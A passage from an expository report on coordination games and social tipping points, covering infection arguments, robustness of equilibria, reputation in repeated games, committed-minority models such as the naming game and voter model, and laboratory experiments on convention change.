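Now add a little doubt. Row sees a number drawn at random from 0 to K − 1. If it is 0, conditions are bad for Row, who will not invest whatever Column does. For every other number, and always for Column, the payoffs are those above. Column sees either Row's number or the number one below it, with equal probability. (If Row's number is 0, the number below it is K − 1.)

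1. Row does not invest after seeing 0.
2. If Column sees 0, Row has seen either 0 or 1, and each is equally likely. Column therefore expects Row not to invest with probability at least 1/2, which is more than 1/3, so Column does not invest either.
3. If Row sees 1, Column has seen either 0 or 1. A Column who saw 0 does not invest, so Row does not invest.
4. The same step applies to Column after seeing 1, to Row after seeing 2, and so on through all the numbers.

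The only equilibrium is that nobody ever invests. With K = 1,000, there is a one in a thousand chance that Row cannot profit from investing, and in the other 999 cases both players would gain if both invested. Game theorists call the reasoning behind this result an "infection argument", and it goes back to Rubinstein's electronic mail game of 1989. In the networks of the earlier sections, B needed at least one actual seed to spread, but here the possibility of a seed is enough.

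### Beliefs as a network

The infection argument is a cascade on a ring. Morris places 2K players in a circle, each of whom plays the investment game with two neighbours, and gives only player 1 bad conditions. Player 1 doesn't invest, so player 2 doesn't, so player 3 doesn't, and so on around the circle until nobody invests. Each odd-numbered player corresponds to Row after seeing one of the possible numbers, and each even-numbered player to Column after seeing one. Game theorists call a player who has seen a particular piece of information a "type" of that player.

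| Players with private information | Agents on a network |
|---|---|
| A type | An agent |
| The probability a type gives to facing another type | The share of an agent's links that go to another agent |
| A type that always plays B | A permanent seed |
| One more step of reasoning | One more round of the cascade |
| A set of types, each at least p sure that the opponent's type is also in the set | A group whose members each have at least share p of their neighbours inside it |

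Morris shows that any game with private information can be translated into a network in this way. The reverse translation requires that the agents divide into groups, one for each player, so that every interaction involves exactly one agent from each group. The weights on the interactions must also have a finite total, because probabilities add up to one. A ring with an even number of agents meets both conditions, but a ring with an odd number fails the first. Morris argues that the first condition is irrelevant for most purposes, because the results depend on an agent's payoff being a sum over its separate interactions.

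The match also shows how much reasoning the argument requires of the players. With K = 1,000, a Row who has seen 500 is 1,000 links from the type with bad conditions in either direction. That player must follow 1,000 steps of the form "the other player won't invest, because they fear that I won't". Agents on a real ring don't have to reason at all, because each one only has to look at its neighbours.

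### Which equilibria survive every small doubt

Kajii and Morris (1995), in *The Robustness of Equilibria to Incomplete Information*, ask which equilibria withstand any doubt of this kind. They consider all the games in which, with probability close to 1, every player knows that their payoffs are those of the original game. In the remaining cases the payoffs can be anything, including ones that commit a player to a single action. An equilibrium is robust if every such game has an equilibrium with nearly the same behaviour.

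Kajii and Morris's main condition for robustness applies when each player i's equilibrium action is a best response whenever i thinks all the others will play theirs with probability at least p_i. If these probabilities add up to less than 1 across the players, the equilibrium is robust. In a two-player coordination game where each player needs a probability of at least q that the other plays B, the equilibrium in which both play B meets this condition if 2q < 1, or q < 1/2. The risk-dominant equilibrium is therefore robust, and they prove that, ties aside, it is the only robust one.

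The reason is the same as for the one-half bound on networks. Suppose two players each need probability p, with p below one half, and there is a doubt with probability ε.

1. A type gives up the equilibrium action only if it is more than 1 − p sure that the other player has given up.
2. Consider the cases in which exactly one player has given up. Their total probability is at most ε at the start.
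3. When a type with probability w gives up, this total loses at least (1 − p)·w and gains at most p·w. It therefore falls by at least (1 − 2p)·w.
4. It can't fall below zero, so the types that give up have a combined probability of at most ε/(1 − 2p). They spread the disturbance to new cases with a probability of at most p·ε/(1 − 2p).

The doubt therefore affects cases whose total probability is at most ε·(1 − p)/(1 − 2p), which is Kajii and Morris's bound for two such players. In the investment game, not investing has p = 1/3, so the bound is 2ε. If there is a 0.1% chance that one player always invests, then in some equilibrium both players refrain from investing at least 99.8% of the time. Investing has p = 2/3, so no bound applies, and a 0.1% chance that one player never invests can end all investment.

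The condition is harder to meet with more players. Ten players in identical positions would each need a p below 1/10. But Morris shows that if each player's payoff is the sum of separate payoffs from each opponent, as in the networks earlier in this report, a p of one half is enough for any number of players.

Some games have no robust equilibrium at all. Kajii and Morris describe three players who each choose heads, tails or a safe option worth 1/4. A player who doesn't play safe gains 1 by differing from one particular opponent and loses 1 by matching, and the opponents form a cycle. The only equilibrium is for all three to play safe, and any player who deviates alone does strictly worse. Yet a tiny chance that two of the players are bound to choose heads or tails can infect every type, so that nobody ever plays safe. The players then avoid all three matching, and each gets about 1/3 on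 average, more than the 1/4 from playing safe.

The importance of these results depends on where the doubt comes from. If each player in the investment game independently had a 1% chance of being bound not to invest, a free player would see only a 1% chance that the other was bound, far below the threshold of 1/3, and would go on investing. Kajii and Morris prove that an equilibrium in which any player who changed strategy alone would do strictly worse is robust if players' information is independent or the number of possible states is limited. Infection requires one player's information to reveal something about the other's, and a long enough chain.

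Such information can arise naturally. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme studied two players who each measure the same payoffs with a small error. Each player's measurement is a good guide to the other's, so fears can spread from one measurement to the next. As the errors shrink, the players end up choosing the risk-dominant behaviour.

Kajii and Morris's bound also assumes that the players start from the same probabilities. They give an example where both players think the doubt very unlikely but disagree about which states are likely, and even a small p isn't enough to contain it. *Incomplete Information Robustness* (2025) uses a weaker definition of robustness, which lets the players correlate their actions in more ways once there is doubt, so every equilibrium that is robust in Kajii and Morris's sense is also robust in this one.

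### A committed type that others imitate

Neither investor has a reason to pretend to be committed, because each moves only once, but people who meet repeatedly can gain by pretending. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) shows that a small chance that a player is committed can greatly change how a long game is played.

In each round, Row and Column either cooperate or defect. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets a > 1 and the other player gets b < 0. Defecting is always better within a single round, so this is not a coordination game. If the number of rounds is fixed and known, both players defect in the last round whatever has happened before. Their choices in the second-to-last round therefore can't affect the last one, so they defect there too, and so on back to the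 first round.

Now suppose Column thinks there is a small probability δ that Row can only play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying Column's previous move.

1. Once everyone knows that Row is an ordinary player, the old argument applies and both defect for the rest of the game, getting nothing more.
2. Column can try cooperating until Row defects, and then defect for ever. With n rounds left, this is worth at least δn + b on average, which is large if n is large.
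3. Row can play tit-for-tat on purpose. Since tit-for-tat repeats Column's moves one round later, Row's total payoff stays within a − b of Column's, so it is large too.
4. If Row ever departs from tit-for-tat, Column learns that Row is an ordinary player. Row gains at most a in that round and nothing afterwards. So Row sticks to tit-for-tat as long as more than (2a − 4b + 2δ)/δ rounds remain.
5. Column knows this. Defecting once and then making up gives Column a + b over two rounds, and Kreps and colleagues assume that this is below 2, which is what Column would get by cooperating in both.

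The number of rounds in which anyone defects therefore stays below a limit that depends on δ but not on the length of the game. With a = 1.5 and b = −1, Row imitates a tit-for-tat player until at most 72 rounds are left if the chance of such a player is 10%, and until at most 702 are left if it is 1%. In a game of 10,000 rounds, even the 1% chance keeps Row playing tit-for-tat for about the first 9,300. Kreps and colleagues note that their bounds are loose, so the final phase may be much shorter. Andreoni and Miller tested the model experimentally in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and found that it predicted behaviour well.

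The doubt can be even more remote. Suppose Row is an ordinary player and Column knows it, but Row isn't sure that Column knows. Row still plays tit-for-tat, hoping to deceive Column, and Column pretends to be deceived because both gain from it.

Whether cooperation can arise depends on the kind of committed player, though. If Column might be someone who enjoys mutual cooperation within a round, and Row is known to be an ordinary player, the only equilibrium is still constant defection. If each might be such a person, cooperation can occur in equilibrium, but there is also an equilibrium without it.

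This cooperation is less durable than a complete cascade, which doesn't need its seeds to stay committed. It ends as soon as Row is known to be an ordinary player, and it breaks down near the end of the game even if nobody has revealed their type.

### Passing mistakes instead of commitment

Imitating tit-for-tat works because Column would expect a tit-for-tat player to keep playing that way. A player who cooperated once by accident would not have this influence. In 1993, Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, and separately Peyton Young and Glenn Ellison, studied populations in which players depart from rational play only by accident. Since the accidents never stop, the population never settles for good, so the question is where it spends most of its time. Game theorists call an equilibrium "stochastically stable" if the share of time the population spends there does not shrink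 to zero as mistakes become extremely rare.

Which behaviour prevails in the long run depends on how many mistakes it takes to leave each one. Suppose 10 agents all revise in every round and respond to the share of the whole population on B, themselves included, with q = 0.4. If everyone is on A, four agents must play B by mistake in the same round to make B everyone's best response. If everyone is on B, seven must play A by mistake to make A the best response. When each agent makes a mistake 1% of the time, the move to B happens about once in 500,000 rounds and the move back to A about once in 860 billion. The population therefore spends almost all its time on B, wherever it started. Rarer mistakes strengthen this result, because leaving B takes three more mistakes than reaching it.

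The risk-dominant behaviour prevails in the long run in a large population because it takes fewer simultaneous mistakes to reach it than to leave it. In the stag hunt, 75 out of 100 hare hunters would have to make a mistake at once to move the population to stag, while 26 mistakes are enough to move it back.

Counting mistakes assumes that they are equally common in both states. If the 10 agents made mistakes 10% of the time when on B but only 0.1% of the time when on A, they would spend nearly all their time on A, even though leaving B takes more mistakes than leaving A.

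Reaching the long-run outcome can also take a very long time. With 100 agents instead of 10, and q still 0.4, the population leaves A only if at least 40 agents make mistakes in the same round. At a 1% error rate, the average wait for that is about 10⁵² rounds. No real population would last that long, so its starting point would determine what people do.

Ellison showed that the wait is far shorter if people respond only to their neighbours. On a ring with q below one half, two adjacent agents on B can convert everyone, so two mistakes are enough. In a ring of 100 agents, some adjacent pair makes a mistake in the same round about once every 100 rounds, and B then takes about 50 more rounds to spread round the ring. Lone mistakes can also join up, which shortens the wait further. A larger ring isn't slower, because it has more pairs who might start the change and B can spread from several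 places at once.

Returning the ring to A takes at least 100 mistakes, one per agent. Without mistakes, the number of agents on B never falls, because each agent on B converts both its neighbours and no agent has more than two neighbours.

In the fully mixed population, each permanent seed replaces one of the mistakes needed to reach B. With 10 seeds among the 100 agents, leaving A takes 30 mistakes instead of 40, and the average wait falls from about 10⁵² rounds to about 10³⁶. With 40 seeds, everyone switches in the next round.

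Seeds can also change which behaviour is favoured in the long run, well before they reach the critical mass. In a fully mixed population of n agents with c seeds, reaching B takes about qn − c mistakes and leaving it takes about (1 − q)n, so B is favoured once the seeds make up more than a share 2q − 1 of the population. When q is 0.6, this is just over 20%, compared with the 60% needed to convert everyone at once. But with 100 agents and 21 seeds, the move to B would still take 39 simultaneous mistakes, and the average wait would be more than 10⁵⁰ rounds. If the population did reach B and the seeds then became free to revert, A would again be favoured in the long run, but in practice everyone would stay on B because leaving it would take 41 simultaneous mistakes.

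## Simulated populations with a committed minority

Most of the percentages quoted as "tipping points" for social change come from models in which agents have no payoffs to maximise. Most agents copy what they see or repeat what they remember, while a committed minority always sticks to B. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) reviews such models and related evidence, and reports critical masses from 3.5% to 40% of the population. Changing only the copying rule can produce a range at least that wide.

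### The naming game

The naming game is a model of how a population agrees on a word for something when nobody is in charge. *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* introduced the simple form that later researchers built on, in which agents may invent any number of words. Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2011), in *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities*, studied a version with only two words, A and B. Each agent keeps a list, which contains A, B or both. Each meeting then goes as follows:

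1. A randomly chosen speaker meets a randomly chosen listener.
2. The speaker says a word from its list. If it has both words, it picks either with equal probability.
3. If the listener already has that word, the meeting succeeds, and both agents delete the other word from their lists.
4. If the listener doesn't have the word, the meeting fails, and the listener adds the word to its list.

Committed agents say B in every meeting and never change their lists. Everyone else starts with A alone.

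An agent that hears B for the first time now has both words, and its next successful meeting determines which one it keeps. While most agents still say A, that word will probably be A, and the agent will forget B.

Let p be the committed fraction. Among the uncommitted, let a be the share of the whole population with only A on their lists, b the share with only B, and m the share with both. In a large population where anyone can meet anyone, these shares change at the rates

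da/dt = m² + a·m − a·b − p·a

db/dt = m² + b·m − a·b + (3/2)·p·m.

One unit of time contains as many meetings as there are agents. In the first equation, m² comes from meetings between two agents with both words. These always succeed, and half of them turn both agents into A-only agents. The term a·m comes from A-only speakers who convert listeners with both words. When an agent with both words speaks to an A-only listener, the meeting is as likely to create an A-only agent as to remove one, so these meetings have no net effect. The two negative terms represent A-only agents who hear B from an ordinary or committed agent and add it to their lists. The factor 3/2 in the second equation arises because an agent with both words always becomes B-only when it listens to a committed agent, and does so half the time when it speaks to one.

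### Why the old consensus disappears near 10 per cent

Let z = a + m, the share of the population who still have A on their lists. Since all the shares add up to one, the first equation simplifies to da/dt = z² − a, so a = z² in any state that has stopped changing. Substituting this into the second equation leaves two possibilities. Either z is 0 and everyone uses B, or

p = 2(1 − z)(z² + z − 1)/(1 + z).

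The right-hand side is 0 at z = 1, where nobody is committed and everyone has A. As z falls, the right-hand side rises to a maximum of 0.098 at z ≈ 0.81, then falls. If the committed fraction is above 9.8%, no value of z satisfies the equation, so there is no steady state in which A persists, and the population moves to B. Below 9.8%, the equation has two solutions. The one with the larger z is stable, and a population settles there if all its uncommitted members start with A.

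| Committed to B | Only A | Both words | Only B (uncommitted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 88.6% | 5.5% | 0.9% |
| 8% | 79.0% | 9.9% | 3.1% |
| 9.79% | 65.0% | 15.6% | 9.6% |
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 90% |

Nearly two thirds of the population still use only A just before the old consensus collapses. A small increase in the committed fraction then removes A altogether.

In a finite population, chance meetings eventually bring everyone to B even if only one agent is committed, because all-B is the only state the process can never leave. Xie and colleagues found that the average time to consensus grows exponentially with population size below the critical fraction, but only logarithmically above it. Doubling the population therefore roughly squares the waiting time below the critical fraction and adds a fixed amount above it. As the committed fraction approaches the critical fraction from below, the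 exponent shrinks as the 1.65th power of the distance between them, so halving that distance divides the exponent by about three.

They also simulated random networks in which agents had ten neighbours on average. In these networks, the old consensus broke down at a slightly smaller committed fraction than when any agent could meet any other, but above that fraction, agents took longer to reach consensus.

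The critical fraction of 10% depends on the details of the rules. It falls to about 7% if only the listener updates its list after a successful meeting, according to *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* (2015). If agents differ in how strongly they are committed, it lies between 10% and 40%, according to *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017). Whether a critical fraction exists at all is less sensitive to the rules. In *Propensity and stickiness in the naming game*, Thompson, Szymanski and Lim (2014) added two parameters for individual behaviour and still found a critical fraction, below which the time to reach consensus grows exponentially with population size and above which it grows logarithmically.

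### Copying without a threshold

The voter model has an even simpler rule, in which an agent copies a randomly chosen neighbour, and it has no critical mass. Mobilia, Petersen and Redner (2007), in *On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model*, added a committed minority of "zealots", voters who never change.

Suppose that anyone can copy anyone and that all the zealots, a fraction p, are on B. A loses an agent when someone on A copies someone on B, which happens at rate a·(b + p). It gains one when an uncommitted agent on B copies someone on A, which happens at rate b·a. The a·b terms cancel, leaving

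da/dt = −p·a.

The number of people on A therefore shrinks exponentially whatever the fraction of zealots, p. It halves about every 7 rounds with 10% zealots and about every 69 with 1%. More zealots speed up the change, but there is no critical fraction below which the old consensus on A is stable, because meetings between ordinary agents convert as many people from A to B as from B to A and so don't counteract the zealots. In the naming game, however, an agent on A switches only after meeting B twice without a successful A meeting in between, which is unlikely while B is rare.

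In a finite voter population, any group of zealots who all hold the same opinion eventually wins, however small the group, and this can happen even on a sparse network. *Commitment versus persuasion in the three-party constrained voter model* (2012) reports that the time a single zealot's opinion takes to spread through a lattice of N voters is proportional to N² on a line, N·ln N on a square grid and N in higher dimensions. By contrast, in a best-response cascade on a large square grid, a single seed converts nobody if the threshold q is above 1/4, however long the process runs.

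When zealots support both sides, neither side wins. Mobilia and colleagues show that the average split among the other voters matches the split among the zealots, so with 20 zealots for B and 10 for A, about two thirds of the others support B on average. How far the split swings around this average depends on the number of zealots, not on their share of the population. With 51 zealots on each side, a population of a million stays between 40:60 and 60:40 about 95% of the time.

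A critical mass appears when agents need reinforcement to switch. Suppose an agent switches only if two randomly chosen people both use the other behaviour. Agents on A then switch at a rate proportional to the square of B's share, which gives a critical mass of 3 − 2√2, or about 17%. This is one case of the model in *Nonlinear q-voter model with inflexible zealots* (2015), where q is the number of people an agent consults, not a payoff threshold. One-sided zealots also always win in that model, but the time they take grows exponentially with population size below the critical mass and logarithmically above it. *Breaking coexistence* (2025) finds that nonlinear copying produces a critical level of zealotry only if agents respond more than proportionally to a behaviour's popularity.

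### How much agents remember

Memory is another source of reinforcement. Wyse and Foxall (2024), in *Opinion response functions are key to understanding tipping of social conventions*, analyse a model in which each agent remembers the last M things it heard and says whichever of A and B is more common among them. If A and B are tied, it says either with equal probability. Damon Centola and colleagues had used this model alongside an experiment with people (see the section on laboratory experiments).

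Let r be the share of all utterances that are B. Once the population settles, each item in an agent's memory is B with probability r. Let Φ(r) be the resulting probability that an uncommitted agent says B. Then

r = p + (1 − p)·Φ(r),

which has the same form as the fixed-point condition for the crowd in an earlier section, with Φ in place of the distribution of thresholds. When M is 1 or 2, Φ(r) = r, and any committed minority wins, as in the voter model. When M is 3, Φ(r) = 3r² − 2r³. That is exactly the curve used for the crowd, so the critical mass is again 1/9. The equation gives these values:

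| Items remembered | Critical mass |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 0 |
| 3 or 4 | 11% |
| 5 or 6 | 17% |
| 25 | 31% |
| More and more | approaches 50% |

A modeller can thus obtain almost any critical mass up to one half by choosing the memory length. Wyse and Foxall's simulations of 10,000 agents agreed closely with the formula. With fewer agents, smaller minorities sometimes succeeded by chance.

Changing how undecided agents behave can create a threshold. In the two-item model, an agent who hears B, then A, then B remembers one of each and is still undecided. Wyse and Foxall tried a variant in which an undecided agent adopts whatever it hears next. This variant has a critical mass between 7% and 8%, while the original has none. The variant has the same rules as the naming game in which only the listener updates, which is why its result agrees with the 7% found for that game.

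### Movement and network structure

In *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026) placed agents on grids and on "small-world" networks, which are rings with a few long-range links. Each ordinary agent adopts the behaviour that was more common among its neighbours over the current round and the previous M rounds, and keeps its current behaviour if there is a tie. Committed agents always play B, and each may swap places with an ordinary neighbour every round.

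The tipping share is the committed fraction at which half the population, including the committed agents, is on B at the end of a run. With 100 agents, a memory of five rounds and runs of 200 rounds, it was between 28% and 40% when the committed agents stayed put. When they moved with a probability of 10% per round, it fell to between 12% and 18%. Moving minorities needed a larger share on networks with more links per agent.

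In these figures, success means that half the population is on B, which is weaker than a complete cascade. At a tipping share of 40%, only about one in six ordinary agents has to be on B to reach that level.

The version without memory or movement is a seeded best-response process with q = 1/2, so the earlier results apply to it. If the committed agents don't move, the share of B that an agent sees never falls. Memory can then delay a cascade but can't change where it stops, and a stopped cascade doesn't restart.

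Movement changes this, partly because agents keep their current behaviour in a tie. On a grid without memory, an agent on A needs three of its four neighbours on B to switch, but an agent on B needs only two to stay. A convert can therefore stay on B after the committed agent moves away. Adoption sometimes falls temporarily when committed agents leave a neighbourhood, which can't happen in a cascade from fixed seeds.

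Shymanski and colleagues found that longer runs lowered the tipping share and longer memories raised it. They conclude that with movement and enough time a minority almost always wins, so they also measured how long full adoption takes. In the formula they fitted to more than 350,000 runs, doubling the committed share cuts this time to about a third. Their longest runs for the tipping share had 5,000 rounds, so the idea that this share eventually falls towards zero is an extrapolation.

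### Meetings in groups

People often settle conventions in groups rather than pairs. Iacopini, Petri and colleagues (2021), in *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention*, extended the naming game to groups in which one agent speaks and all the others listen. Under their main rule, the group can agree on the spoken word only if every listener already has it, and even then the members delete the other word only with probability β. Listeners who lack the spoken word add it to their lists.

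In simulations using contact data from a French high school with 327 people, in groups of two to five, a single committed agent (0.3% of the population) converted everyone in about 95% of runs when β = 0.336. With β = 1, as in the standard game, the single agent made no progress.

A calculation for pairs explains most of why a minority does better when people are reluctant to change. In a population where almost everyone else has only A, an agent with both words speaks once and listens once per round on average.

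- As a speaker, it says B half the time and teaches it to a new agent. The other half of the time it says A and, with probability β, forgets B.
- As a listener, it hears A and forgets B with probability β.

An agent who knows both words teaches B to half an agent per round on average and forgets it at a rate of 3β/2. If β is below 1/3, B spreads faster than agents forget it, so it needs no critical mass. If β is just above 1/3, a small number of committed agents is enough to make B spread. The minority benefits because agents are reluctant to drop a word but still learn new ones readily.

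If β is very low, people rarely drop either word, so the two coexist. Iacopini and colleagues simulated populations with 3% committed agents on six sets of real contact data, including emails and the co-sponsoring of bills in the US Congress. At β = 0.28 the words coexisted, at β = 0.41 B took over completely, and at high β the old word survived.

The range of β over which B took over shrank as groups grew from two members to five, then widened for much larger groups, such as those of 40. In a larger group it is less likely that every listener already knows B, but each agreement converts more people. With groups of three and 8% committed agents, B won even at β = 1 if one listener who knew the word was enough for the group to agree, but not if all the listeners had to know it.

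### Zealots who always cooperate

Payoffs return in evolutionary game theory, but agents there imitate successful behaviour instead of calculating a best response. Cardillo and Masuda (2019), in *Critical mass effect in evolutionary games triggered by zealots*, added zealots who always cooperate to populations that otherwise began with everyone defecting. An ordinary agent compares its payoff with that of another agent and copies the other's behaviour with probability

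1/(1 + e^(−w·Δ)),

where Δ is the other agent's payoff minus its own and w is the "selection pressure", which sets how much payoffs matter.

In simulations of 10,000 agents, the stag hunt, a coordination game, tipped sharply to full cooperation when about 15% of agents were zealots. The same rule produced no tipping in the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is always the better choice for the individual, or in the hawk–dove game, where each player does better by doing the opposite of the other. In the hawk–dove game, zealots reduced cooperation among the other agents, who did better by exploiting them. Other drivers respond in the same offsetting way when they avoid the road that stubborn drivers always take.

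The 15% figure is sensitive to the selection pressure, w. Cardillo and Masuda also solved equations for an infinite population playing a stag hunt in which cooperating is the better choice once half the others cooperate, so q is 1/2. At the selection pressure used in the simulations, tipping required about 0.4 zealots per ordinary agent, or 29% of the whole population. At a tenth of that pressure, it required about 0.08, or 7% of the population. At ten times the pressure, they found no tipping in the range they studied.

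This pattern follows from the copying formula. If w is zero, payoffs don't matter and agents copy at random, as in the voter model, where any number of zealots is enough. If w is very large, agents copy only those who do better, and cooperators do better only once they make up at least a share q of the population. The critical mass then approaches 50%, the value for best-response play when everyone sees everyone.

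In the prisoner's dilemma, no number of seeds can make cooperation a best response. Yet Cardillo and Masuda found that on networks with a few highly connected agents, zealots greatly increased cooperation once zealots made up more than about a quarter of the population. They also found a critical mass in fully mixed populations under another imitation rule. Agents that copy successful neighbours can end up cooperating even though they would earn more by defecting.

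### If the committed minority stops

In both the naming game and the voter model, a fully converted population stays on B even without committed members, since nobody is left to say A. If the minority drops its commitment before everyone has converted, the outcome differs between the two models.

In the voter model without zealots, if everyone has the same number of neighbours, the chance that B eventually wins equals its current share. With 1% zealots for B, it takes about 230 rounds to bring 90% of a large population to B. If the zealots then become ordinary voters, there is still a 10% chance that everyone returns to A.

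In a large population playing the naming game, the word with more supporters wins once nobody is committed. If a minority of 8% committed to B drops its commitment after the population has settled, 79% use only A and 11% use only B at that point, so A recovers completely. The minority has to stay committed until B is ahead, whereas each seed in a best-response cascade only has to keep the behaviour until enough of its own neighbours have adopted it.

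### Why the percentages do not transfer

The critical masses above depend on how many times an agent must encounter B before changing, how long it remembers, how readily it drops the old behaviour, whether the minority moves, and how long the simulation runs. The payoff table of a coordination game includes none of these factors.

A and B are also interchangeable in the naming game, the voter model and the memory model, so a minority needs the same share to replace A with B as to replace B with A. In a best-response cascade, the threshold is q for switching to B and 1 − q for switching to A, which is why spreading stag hunting in the earlier stag hunt took three times as many committed players as spreading hare hunting. If everyone has the same threshold, a 10% minority is enough in a fully mixed population only if q is at most 0.1. In the simple payoff table, this means that the payoff from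 matching on B is at least nine times the payoff from matching on A.

Agents in the copying models also respond to repetition. One committed neighbour who keeps saying B will eventually convert an agent in the voter model, and can do so in the naming game. An agent playing best responses counts its neighbours on B, so a single committed neighbour among ten has the same effect in the hundredth round as in the first. If q is 0.4, that agent needs four neighbours on B to switch. Whether it gets them depends on where the seeds are and how the network connects them, so the same 10% of seeds may convert everyone in one network and nobody in another.

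## Laboratory experiments with people

In models, the critical mass can be almost any size, depending on how agents remember and react. In the laboratory, experimenters can fix the payoffs, count the committed players and observe how real people react.

### Confederates who push a new name

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues recruited 194 people online and randomly assigned them to ten groups of 20 to 30. Everyone in a group saw the same picture of a face. In each round, each player and a randomly chosen partner typed a name for the face at the same time. Both gained 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't, though nobody's total could fall below zero. Each player then saw the name the partner had typed. Players didn't know how large their group was, and they earned nothing extra if the whole group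 agreed.

Every group soon settled on one name. Then a committed minority of confederates, whom the experimenters had instructed in advance, all began typing a different name, such as "Mary", and kept typing it until the game ended. Other players couldn't tell who the confederates were, so the confederates could influence them only by repeating the name, not through authority or reputation.

The ten groups formed five pairs. In each pair, one group had a minority below 25% and the other had a minority of 25% or more.

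- In the five groups with smaller minorities, the largest of which was 21%, the old name survived. Some players tried the new name but went back to the old one. In the last round, only 6% of ordinary players on average were using the new name.
- In the groups with 25% to 27% confederates, between 72% and 100% of ordinary players adopted the new name. With 31%, all of them did.

In one pair, the successful minority had just one more member than the unsuccessful one.

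### Why a quarter was enough

Judging by the payoffs alone, a much larger minority would be needed to change the group's choice. A match pays 20 cents more than a mismatch whichever name the players use, so the threshold q is one half. Best-response players who could see the whole group would switch only if confederates made up half of it.

Players saw only one partner per round and had to judge the group from the names they remembered. Some met several confederates in a short time and concluded that the new name was now the more common. Each player who switched for this reason then made the new name more visible to others.

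Centola and colleagues predicted the critical mass with the memory model from the previous section, where M is the number of names an agent remembers. They estimated M from earlier experiments on the same website by finding the value that best predicted players' choices. With M = 12, their simulations of large populations and the model's formula both give a critical mass of 24.2%.

The prediction is less precise than it looks because the memory length, M, is hard to estimate. Centola and colleagues found that the model predicted about 80% of choices for any memory longer than about ten names, and they describe 12 as a lower bound. A longer memory would mean a higher critical mass. They also infer from the outcomes that M is between 9 and 13, since a committed minority of 21% failed and one of 25% succeeded. That range corresponds to critical masses of 22% to 26%.

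The short games also make the threshold harder to locate. The groups played about 45 rounds on average, and in simulations that short, minorities of 25% to 30% did not always finish converting the population. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a threshold exists and that it was well above 10% and well below 50% in these groups. It is weaker evidence that the threshold was 25%, and Centola and colleagues don't expect that figure to be universal.

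The result counts against the naming game as a model of these players, because the naming game predicts that 10% is enough. It differs from the memory model only in the rule that ordinary agents follow. The memory model is imperfect too, and gets about a fifth of choices wrong. One possible reason is that inertia and trend-seeking also affect people's choices. In *Collective patterns of social diffusion are shaped by individual inertia and trend-seeking*, 148 people in small groups chose repeatedly between two strategies after seeing how many others had picked each one in the previous round. Models without inertia and trend-seeking gave unrealistic patterns of individual behaviour.

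Players in the naming experiment also had no reason to prefer either name. Centola and colleagues added a preference to simulations of the memory model. When ordinary agents got twice as much from matching on the new name, a minority of less than 10% was enough, and the formula gives the same result. When they got twice as much from matching on the old name, a committed minority could still win. Centola and colleagues call the extra numbers needed to overcome a bias towards the old convention marginal, but the formula gives a critical mass of about 43% for this bias. People who are attached to a convention may therefore be much harder to move than people naming a stranger's face.

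### If the confederates had stopped

The confederates were permanent seeds by design. Their success shows that a minority can change a group's convention while it keeps promoting a new one, but not whether the group would have kept the new name without them.

In the memory model, as in the naming game, the more common name wins in a large population once nobody is committed. In the least successful of the groups that tipped, 72% of ordinary players had adopted the new name by the end, so the model predicts that the name would have lasted if the confederates had then begun to play like everyone else.

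If the confederates had stopped earlier, the old name might have returned. In the model with 25% confederates, the new name spreads most slowly when about one ordinary player in ten uses it, because there are then only just enough confederates for it to keep spreading. If they stopped at that point, the old name would return. An experiment could test this by withdrawing the confederates from some groups early and from others only after the new name had a clear majority. If the model is right, groups with identical minorities would end up with different names, depending only on when the confederates were withdrawn.

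### Paying half the group to switch

Many real conventions show which side a person is on, whereas a name for a stranger's face means nothing to the players. In *Group identities can undermine social tipping after intervention*, Ehret, Constantino and colleagues ran online coordination games in the weeks around the 2020 US presidential election. They analysed 805 participants in 68 groups. Each group started with 12 people, either all Democrats or all Republicans, but the experimenters didn't tell them that they shared a party.

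In each period, players met a random partner and chose one of two options. A match on either option paid 200 points and a mismatch paid 50, so q was again one half. After 10 to 20 periods, by which time a group had usually settled on one option, the experimenters changed the payoffs for only a random half of the players. These "targeted" players now got 350 points for choosing the other option, whatever their partner did. A hundred points were worth a dollar, and five randomly chosen periods counted towards the final payment.

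The experimenters' payments gave targeted players a reason to switch even if nobody else did, so these players were seeds. The payments continued until the end of the game. If all six targeted players in a group of 12 switched, each of the others would have six of their 11 possible partners on the new option, just over half. If the others played their best responses, they would then all switch too.

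In some groups, the two options were the symbols @ and #. In the others, they were pictures of a triumphant Biden and a triumphant Trump. The payoffs were identical. Without exception, the groups with pictures first settled on their own party's candidate, so switching meant choosing the opponent's victory. The shares choosing the new option in the last period were roughly as follows:

| | Neutral symbols | Political pictures |
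|---|---|---|
| Targeted players | 94% | 66% |
| Other players | 76% | 22% |

With neutral symbols, the change spread well beyond the people the experimenters paid. With pictures, about a third of the targeted players turned down at least 150 points per period to avoid choosing the other side's candidate. The groups never settled on either option, and players kept losing money through mismatches.

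Identity may have blocked the change mainly by reducing the number of seeds. When only two thirds of the targeted players switched, an untargeted player in an average group saw about 46% of the others choose the new option. That is just below half, so staying with the old option paid more. Untargeted players may also have disliked the other side's picture, but the two motives are hard to separate in this experiment because both favour staying.

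There is fairly strong evidence that party feeling was responsible. Players with more polarised feelings about the parties or candidates were less likely to switch when the options were pictures, but not when they were symbols. Prompting people to see their party as more central to their identity had the same effect. Weaker evidence suggested that groups that settled quickly were harder to move afterwards, whatever the labels.

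Since the payments never stopped, this experiment doesn't show whether the change would outlast them either. In the groups with neutral symbols, about 85% of players were on the new option at the end. It would still have been the best response under the original payoffs, so the change would probably have lasted. In the groups with pictures, fewer than half the players were on the new option even with the payments, and without them the targeted players would have had no financial reason to choose it.

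### Norm change without planted seeds

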